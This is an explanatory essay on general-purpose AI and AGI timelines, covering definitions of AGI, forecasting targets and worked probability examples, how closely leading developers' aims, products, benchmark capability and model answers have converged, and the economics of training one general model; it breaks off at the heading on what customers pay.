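# Convergence on General-Purpose AI and What It Implies for AGI Timelines

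## What counts as general-purpose AI and as an AGI forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which reviews nine definitions of AGI, traces the phrase to a 1997 article on military technology. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now name AGI as their goal, and governments and investors want to know when it might arrive.

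In AI forecasting, a timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the dates when a defined capability might first exist. Two forecasters can name different years because they disagree about the pace of progress or because they define AGI differently.

### Specialised and general-purpose systems

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at that task. It cannot draft a letter or find a bug in a program. The technology behind ChatGPT, by contrast, writes programs, summarises meetings, drafts emails and operates spreadsheets and calendars, according to The Star's *What exactly are AI companies trying to build?* (2025).

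A general-purpose model is a single model that performs many unrelated kinds of task without anyone rebuilding it for each. Engineers would have to collect new data and retrain AlphaFold to give it a new kind of job, whereas the user of a general-purpose model can often just describe the job in a sentence or two.

### How developers make and use a general-purpose model

General-purpose AI starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs text, and usually images, through the network and has it predict each token (a short word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The penalty for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, so it is about 0.7 if the network gave that token a 50% chance and about 4.6 if it gave 1%.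 An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network comes to encode a good deal of grammar, chemistry and French because they help with prediction, even though nobody programs them in.

A freshly pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question or finishing a job. Developers close much of that gap with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be another model trained on people's preferences between answers, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Automatic checks are easy to repeat millions of times, so this training suits mathematics and code better than work whose quality takes months to judge.

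Performance also depends on how much computation a model uses after training. A model can write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and submit the best. If a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten of them produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89%. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify a successful one. Because a model's score depends on its effort setting, and the setting affects the price, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, lists each model with its setting. In April 2026 it found that running its tests cost about 30% less with GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" than with Claude Opus 4.7 at "max".

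Tools turn the model into an agent. Engineers wrap it in software, called a scaffold or harness, that supplies a goal and a set of permitted actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a program. The model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. Long jobs are hard because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake will complete a hundred steps without error only about 37% of the time.

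### Breadth, skill and autonomy

The "Levels of AGI" framework by Morris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems separately on breadth, which is either narrow or general, and on skill, which has five levels above "No AI". An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th, and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, justifies comparing AI with skilled people because employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random.

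Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. They decline to specify what share of tasks counts as "most", except that it will be very high and probably less than 100%. In 2023 they judged chatbots Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging overall. Their September 2025 revision, which predates the models of 2026, still marked Competent AGI as "not yet achieved".

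*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, replaces the two-valued measure of breadth with five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they did this because they think breadth has more than two degrees. Their objection seems right for forecasting, since a system that can do half of all office work matters a great deal but fits neither label. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds the concern that there is no settled procedure for changing the levels or their tests, and that decisions about them remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them.

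Autonomy has its own scale in the framework, running from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher settings workable, but designers and users choose the setting, so a company could build an AGI and give it little autonomy. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become workable at around the Exceptional level of capability. Developers have since sold agents that attempt software tasks that would take a person hours, without any agreement that their models had passed the Emerging level. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, limits its concern to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, a combination it finds only in humans so far.

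Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measure how close an AI is to AGI as a percentage. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model in intelligence testing, and give each 10% of the total score, awarded in smaller blocks. Common sense, for example, is worth 2%, which a model earns by scoring above 85% on a public test of physical intuition and above 80% on one of everyday morality, without search or other outside tools.

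On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but 7 out of 10 for reasoning about novel problems, 4 for visual processing and 0 for storing new long-term memories. The total can therefore mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn. A system that scored 90% overall but 0 for memory storage would still start every job with no memory of earlier ones. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues more broadly that existing measures leave out parts of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with human performance.

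The two approaches differ on workarounds. A model can make up for its lack of lasting memory by keeping notes in a file or holding a whole project in its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" that hide a missing ability and break down over weeks of work. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can accomplish, however it does so. This second view is more useful for forecasts about jobs or security, provided the test includes tasks long enough for the workarounds to fail.

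### The targets that forecasters use

Forecasters also differ over which stage they are dating. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. Productivity gains from electricity across American manufacturing came two to four decades after its adoption. Software spreads faster, and Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming as long a gap for AI.

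The table compares the main targets on three points that move the date.

| Target | What has to be true | Cost | Physical work | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems beat people at most economically valuable work | No condition | Unclear | Arguably implied |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Must undercut people | Included | Not required |
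| Full automation of labour | The same holds for every occupation | Must undercut people | Included | Not required |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests | No condition | None | Not required |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes four harder tests | No condition | Assembly of a model car | Not required |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | None in the short definition | Largely excluded | Not required |
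| Automated Coder | A leading developer would sooner lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding | Implied in the choice | None | Inside the developer |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Roughly, a developer would prefer the AI alone to the best human researchers without AI | Implied in the choice | None | Inside the developer |

OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to "most economically valuable work" but does not say whether that includes plumbing and surgery. Morris and colleagues doubt that it does, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, so law or public distrust could delay when a technically capable system counts as AGI. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that new principles from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, place less emphasis on AGI than before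 and more on present-day concerns.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has two meanings. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The large surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues use the much harder definition in the table. Sarma and colleagues give both definitions in one report. They also describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, whereas Grace and her colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. In principle, machines that can do every task can fill every occupation, yet respondents to the same surveys put the two milestones decades apart.

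Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts, needs questions that someone can settle. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the Metaculus criteria for "weakly general AI". A single system must pass a form of the Turing test, score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge (sentences whose pronouns only make sense with some knowledge of the world), reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A developer could train one model specifically for the puzzles, the exam and the game, and its success would show little about whether it could do an accountant's job. To count as the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, score highly on expert questions and programming problems, and robotically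 assemble a model car from written instructions. The assembly requirement may well be the last one met, in which case the forecast is largely about robotics.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, sets a high bar for desk work and excludes most manual work. The Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group interested in when AI starts to speed up its own development. Neither milestone requires AI to be good at law or nursing, so either could arrive well before AGI in the usual sense.

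### Reading a timeline

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster holds the following beliefs about one of these targets. The numbers are an invention.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 9% | 34% |
| 2030 | 7% | 41% |
| 2031 | 5% | 46% |
| 2032 | 4% | 50% |
| 2033–2039 | 20% | 70% |
| 2040–2059 | 15% | 85% |
| 2060 or later | 10% | 95% |
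| Never | 5% | 100% |

Her median is 2032, the year in which the running total of her probabilities reaches 50%. She gives a 25% chance to arrival before 2029, and 30% to arrival after 2039 or never. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. A newspaper could report either year as her prediction and give readers quite different impressions of the same beliefs. Timelines often have this shape, with a peak in the near future and a long tail of later dates, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could be delayed almost indefinitely. Averaging the dates doesn't help, because the forecast includes the possibility that AGI never arrives.

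The median also moves later as time passes without AGI, even if the forecaster's views haven't otherwise changed. If 2029 begins without AGI, she strikes out the first two rows and rescales the remaining 75% to 100%. Half of that 75% is 37.5%, so her new median is where the old running total reaches 62.5%. If she spreads the 2033–2039 block evenly, that is around 2037, about five years later than her original median.

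Many published forecasts are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, gives its median year on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. If someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median year assuming it does is 2045, they give it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2045 (0.8 × 0.5).

Other forecasts assume that no government or developer deliberately slows AI development. Suppose the table above makes this assumption, and the forecaster thinks a deliberate slowdown is 30% likely and that, if it happens, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. Her overall probability for that date is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. If the chance of arrival with a slowdown reaches 40% by the end of 2039, her overall median is about 2036, four years later than the table's.

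## How similar the leading developers' aims and systems have become

A trend in AI capability is a better guide to the future if several companies follow it, because it then depends less on any one company's plans and luck. Companies can resemble one another in their stated aims, their products, their models' capabilities, and the answers those models give. Their products have clearly converged since 2024. The evidence on capability and behaviour is more mixed, and stated aims are the hardest to interpret, because a company can announce a goal without committing much to it.

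### Stated aims

The table lists the term each of nine leading developers has used for its goal. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive work.

| Developer | Term | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI | Its 2018 charter commits it to making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | Its head, Demis Hassabis, names AGI as the company's goal |
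| DeepSeek | AGI | It describes its work as an attempt to unravel the mystery of AGI |
| Alibaba | Both | Chief executive Eddie Wu called AGI a stage on the way to superintelligence (2025) |
| Meta | Superintelligence | Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone (2025) |
| Microsoft | Superintelligence | Its AI head, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence" (2025) |
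| Anthropic | Neither | Chief executive Dario Amodei prefers "powerful AI" (2024) |
| xAI | Neither | Its founding mission is to understand the universe (2023) |
| Mistral | Neither | It wants to put frontier AI in everyone's hands |

Some developers' aims are more alike than the terms they use for them. *The Star* reported in 2025 that Amodei expects something like a "country of geniuses in a data centre" that works on the biggest scientific problems. Such a system would satisfy most definitions of AGI. xAI's mission does not mention AGI, although its founder, Elon Musk, often predicts it. Mistral is a clearer exception. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI, yet his company also trains general-purpose language models.

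Ambitious goals help companies recruit researchers and raise money, and companies revise them. OpenAI's 2026 principles, for example, give AGI less prominence than before. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, says in The Star's guide that greed, ego and fear of missing out drive much of the race. Spending is not clear evidence of intent either, because companies can use the same data centres to pursue AGI or to sell products. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the industry to use about 10% of its new infrastructure to build AI and 80% to 90% to deliver it to customers, so a company that only wanted to sell office software would need most of the same buildings.

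### Products

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer. By the end of April 2025 DeepSeek, xAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Google all had reasoning models on the market. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists three changes within the same few months: models began to produce written reasoning, developers did much more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and models used more computation per answer. The controls are now similar too, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 all offering named effort settings such as "high" or "max".

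Coding agents spread just as fast. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba had comparable command-line tools by July, and Mistral followed in December. Alibaba adapted its tool from code that Google had published.

The companies differ more in how they earn money from these systems. In 2025, according to The Star, Google was taking in US$54 billion a quarter from search advertising. OpenAI sold subscriptions at US$20 a month, which fewer than 6% of ChatGPT's users paid for. xAI offered artificial companions through a US$300 subscription, and Meta found that advertisements created with new AI techniques were almost 7% more likely to attract a click. Developers also disagree about giving models away. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish their leading systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.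 OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs, although OpenAI published a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Alibaba does both. These differences affect how easily a rival can study or reuse a system, but not the general design of the product.

### Capability

A single benchmark is a poor ruler for comparing developers. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, strong ones all score near 100% on an easy one, and few models have taken the same set of tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by estimating one capability score per model from many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. For each model and benchmark, they assume that

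predicted score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α is large if the questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then raises the score a lot. It is small if the questions range from easy to very hard. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens near 0% and 100%.

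On the scale Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 2, GPT-4's predicted score would be σ(2 × −0.4), or 31%, and GPT-5's would be σ(2 × 0.65), or 79%.

Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α by finding the values that most closely reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder, and a model tested only on the second can then be placed on the common scale. The scale is arbitrary because the predictions stay the same if every C and D shifts by the same amount or if the unit changes. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and refits the whole index as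 new results arrive. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the paper on the method, and two of its employees are among the five authors. Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI found that 17 models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, held the lead between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

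The lead passed between companies less often than those figures suggest. The dates show that one OpenAI model replaced another when o1 passed o1-mini, when GPT-5 passed o3-pro, and when GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did take first place from OpenAI in November 2025, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed it 23 days later by 1.3 points, well within the margin of error. More frequent releases also shorten each model's time in first place, whether or not rivals have drawn closer.

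The gaps between the developers' best models are more informative. These are the models' scores in Epoch AI's data for June 2026, with an uncertainty range for each.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
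| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 148.6–158.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 146.2–155.3 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were level, and Google was about six points behind them. The gap between the top and bottom models was 12 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If that relationship still held in June, the top models could handle tasks five or six times as long as the bottom model could.

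The gap between developers can also widen. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so they concluded that the companies were probably a few months apart. As of June 2026, xAI's best model scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before xAI's model.

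A second index ranks the leaders similarly. Version 4.2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as of 4 September 2026, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with Meta third among developers. Astra scored four points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis withholds some of its test material so that developers cannot tune their models to it, which makes the agreement about the top two more convincing. Third place is less certain, because Google held it on the ECI in June.

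Model capabilities still differ by country. Epoch AI reports that every model to lead the ECI since 2023 has come from an American developer, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Open-weight models also trail the leaders, by an average of four months between January and late May 2026 on a generous test by Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which it matched the leading model. It resampled the benchmark results many times, refitted the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as a match if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the refits. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score. The average gap in capability was 8 ECI points.

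Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, so the comparison shows no sign that open-weight models are catching up. The true gap may well be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to the public ones. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, they trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

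### What a single capability score leaves out

A single number for each model predicts its benchmark results surprisingly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions had an average R² of 0.81, meaning they accounted for about 81% of the variation between models' scores. The average was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. A model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding and science too.

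The strong fit does not show that models have a single underlying faculty, because the dataset spans several years and newer models are better at almost everything. Height, vocabulary and arithmetic likewise rise together among children aged five to fifteen, because older children tend to be ahead in all three. Among models from the same month, the single number would probably explain much less. The fit does limit how far developers can have specialised, at least on the tests in the index. If one company had built models that were superb at mathematics but could not code, and another had done the reverse, a single number could not describe both companies' models.

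The remaining errors show where developers differ. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug-fixing in real software, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on which a model can score several points above or below its general ECI.

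Even small differences of this kind can matter to a buyer, and the index may miss larger ones. Epoch AI notes that the ECI, like two other measures it studied, is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The developers' systems could differ much more in how well they run a negotiation or manage a building project, and the index might not show it.

The ECI's units are also open to question. Epoch AI holds that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals, as degrees Celsius do. If the essay is right, the order of the developers in the table is more trustworthy than the distances between them. Lags in months avoid part of this problem because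 they depend on when a model reached a level, not how high the level is.

### Behaviour

Models with equal scores can still fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers counted how often a pair chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

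When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so they would have agreed a third of the time by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Accuracy mattered more than whether the models had the same developer. By the study's regression for Helm, two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74% of their shared errors, while having the same developer adds only about two percentage points.

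Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because people who write multiple-choice tests include wrong options that look right, and human test-takers fall for the same ones. Answer keys also contain mistakes. When a key is wrong, good models agree on the correct answer and the study counts it as a shared error. Such questions make up more of the apparent errors as models improve, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

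Models also appear to make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own labels. The models' departures from those labels were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for a typical pair, although quirks in the human labels could also produce this pattern. The researchers then simulated a market in which each of 20 employers interviews the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere when each employer used a randomly chosen model, compared with only about 0.3% when employers chose applicants at random. Some of that 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down, but the result still shows that different companies' models provide less independent judgement than they appear to.

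Different models tend to give similar answers even to requests with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests based on ones that people had sent to chatbots, and collected 50 answers to each from each of more than 70 models, using settings that encourage variety. Software then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical answers have a similarity of 1. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while answers to the same request from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

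Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are the wrong comparison, because any two descriptions of an iPhone case share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They instead measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs passed 0.8, the main threshold for convergence in the original study. Jiang and colleagues now present their comparison with unrelated answers only as a reference for the scale. Some of the effect remains after the correction, since the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

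The best-known example in the dispute is the request to write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers from 25 models fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in only 14%, and there were many other small groups. In a set of the original answers from 43 models, rivers appeared in 90.2%. These results disprove the description of two clusters but still show striking agreement. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, which makes it a favourable example for the claim that models answer alike, and that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

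Neither team collected answers from people, so their results cannot show whether models are more alike than human writers are. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison on creative tasks and found much more similarity among models than among people. They also cite work by Goel and colleagues, who used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Together these results are fair evidence that models from different companies behave alike, but weaker evidence that they are becoming more alike, because none of the studies followed a fixed set of developers over time.

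### Rival approaches and missing models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta around the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence. He argues that models that learn mainly by predicting text will not reach human-level intelligence, because text contains little about how the physical world behaves. In the design he favours, one network condenses a stretch of video into a summary, and another predicts the summary of what will happen next. A planner can then search for the actions whose predicted results come closest to a goal. Since the system never has to predict every pixel, it can ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. LeCun also wants machines with broad, human-level abilities, so he differs from the other developers more in method than in aim. Because his method is different, an index of language-model benchmarks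 would be a poor way to detect his success.

Specialised firms are missing from the comparison for a similar reason. Isomorphic Labs, a Google spin-off, aims to make money by helping drug companies use technology such as AlphaFold. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, and a protein-folding system could not attempt most of the tests. Indices like the ECI therefore measure convergence among companies that have already chosen to build general models, not the share of the AI industry that has made that choice.

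Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable systems, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include Google DeepMind's unreleased AI Co-Mathematician and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but neither has an ECI score. If the leaders hold back more than their rivals do, the real gap is wider than the published one, and a company could be well ahead for months while appearing level in the table.

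## Why developers build one general model instead of many specialised ones

The leading language-model developers train one general model, usually in a few sizes, and sell it for programming, law, translation and customer service. A company with a few billion dollars could instead train a separate system for each job. The developers' reasons for building a general model matter for timelines, because money spent on one brings AGI closer even if it comes from customers who only want better software.

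### Predictable returns to a large training run

Developers can estimate fairly well how much a bigger training run will improve a model's predictions. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results to a formula, known as a scaling law:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

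The loss is the average penalty for errors in predicting the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

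Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the model-size term by a little more than half, and each tenfold increase in text cuts the data term by a little less than half, so returns diminish smoothly.

The formula also helps a developer divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a larger model has to be trained on less text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss came from too little text. DeepMind therefore trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same computing budget. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about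 1.94. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. A small drop in loss can therefore accompany a visible gain in skill, although the formula doesn't predict which skills will improve.

This predictability encourages large investments. A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, so it cannot learn by trial and error at full size. It can instead train small models, fit a curve to their results and extrapolate. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a working paper on the economics of AI, argues that scaling laws matter because they reduce companies' uncertainty about how much to invest. The extrapolation is still imperfect. When Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted data from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments in *Chinchilla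 Scaling* (2024), they got noticeably different constants, although they agreed that model size and training text should grow roughly in proportion.

If a developer split Chinchilla's computing budget equally between 25 models, each with a fifth of the parameters and a fifth of the text, the formula would give each a loss of about 2.09, worse than Gopher's. This comparison overstates the disadvantage of specialised models, because a legal model needs to predict only legal text. Specialised models are more often limited by a shortage of data. If a field has only 10 billion tokens of writing and the same constants apply, the data term is about 0.65, four times Chinchilla's, and adding parameters will not reduce it. The specialised model can improve much further only if text from outside the field helps.

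### Transfer between tasks

Text from outside a model's specialty often helps it, because training on one task can improve performance on another. Researchers call this transfer. For example, a contract and a medical leaflet share most of their grammar, and a model that has learned to track quantities in physics problems can use some of that skill when it reads a company's accounts.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much training on English text helps a model learn the programming language Python. It compared models trained only on Python with models trained on English first, and calculated how much more Python the first group would have needed to match the second. When Python was scarce, training on English was worth many times the Python data the model actually had, and larger models benefited more. The benefit disappeared when Python was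 plentiful, and the English training could even do slight harm.

Generality should therefore help most in jobs that produce little usable data, as most office work probably does. It should help least in fields with huge datasets of their own, especially if those data are very unlike text. It is also less clear how far gains from reinforcement learning transfer to other fields, since developers concentrate that training on mathematics and code.

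### Economies of scale and scope

A general model also spreads the cost of pretraining over many uses. Korinek and Vipra distinguish a large fixed cost for pretraining, a much smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each use, and a low cost for each answer. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computation used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o output, which was probably close to the cost of producing them.

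High fixed costs and low running costs create economies of scale, so the average cost per answer falls as the developer sells more answers. Generality adds economies of scope, which exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could make them. The same model can copy-edit an article, plan a holiday and look for errors in a program, so the developer pays for pretraining once for all three products.

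As an invented example, suppose a general model costs $5 billion to train and a specialised model costs $200 million for each application. The two approaches cost the same at 25 applications ($5 billion ÷ $200 million). At 100 applications, the general model costs $50 million per application, a quarter of the cost of a specialised model.

The general model needs more uses to break even if it has to be adapted for each one and costs more to run. Suppose adaptation costs $20 million per use, and the larger model needs $50 million more computing per use over its lifetime. In millions of dollars, the costs are then equal when 5,000 + 70n = 200n, where n is the number of uses, so the general model becomes cheaper at the 39th use.

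Open-weight models make a much bigger difference. If a company can download one and turn it into an adequate specialist for $5 million, a $5 billion general model has to serve more than 1,000 uses to be cheaper. The specialist is cheap only because someone else paid for the pretraining. Economies of scope therefore explain why some company should train a general model, but not why that company should profit from it.

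If several companies sell close substitutes, competition can push prices down to the cost of running the models and leave nothing to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra saw this problem in the market of November 2024. Sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard of users' preferences, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

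### What customers pay

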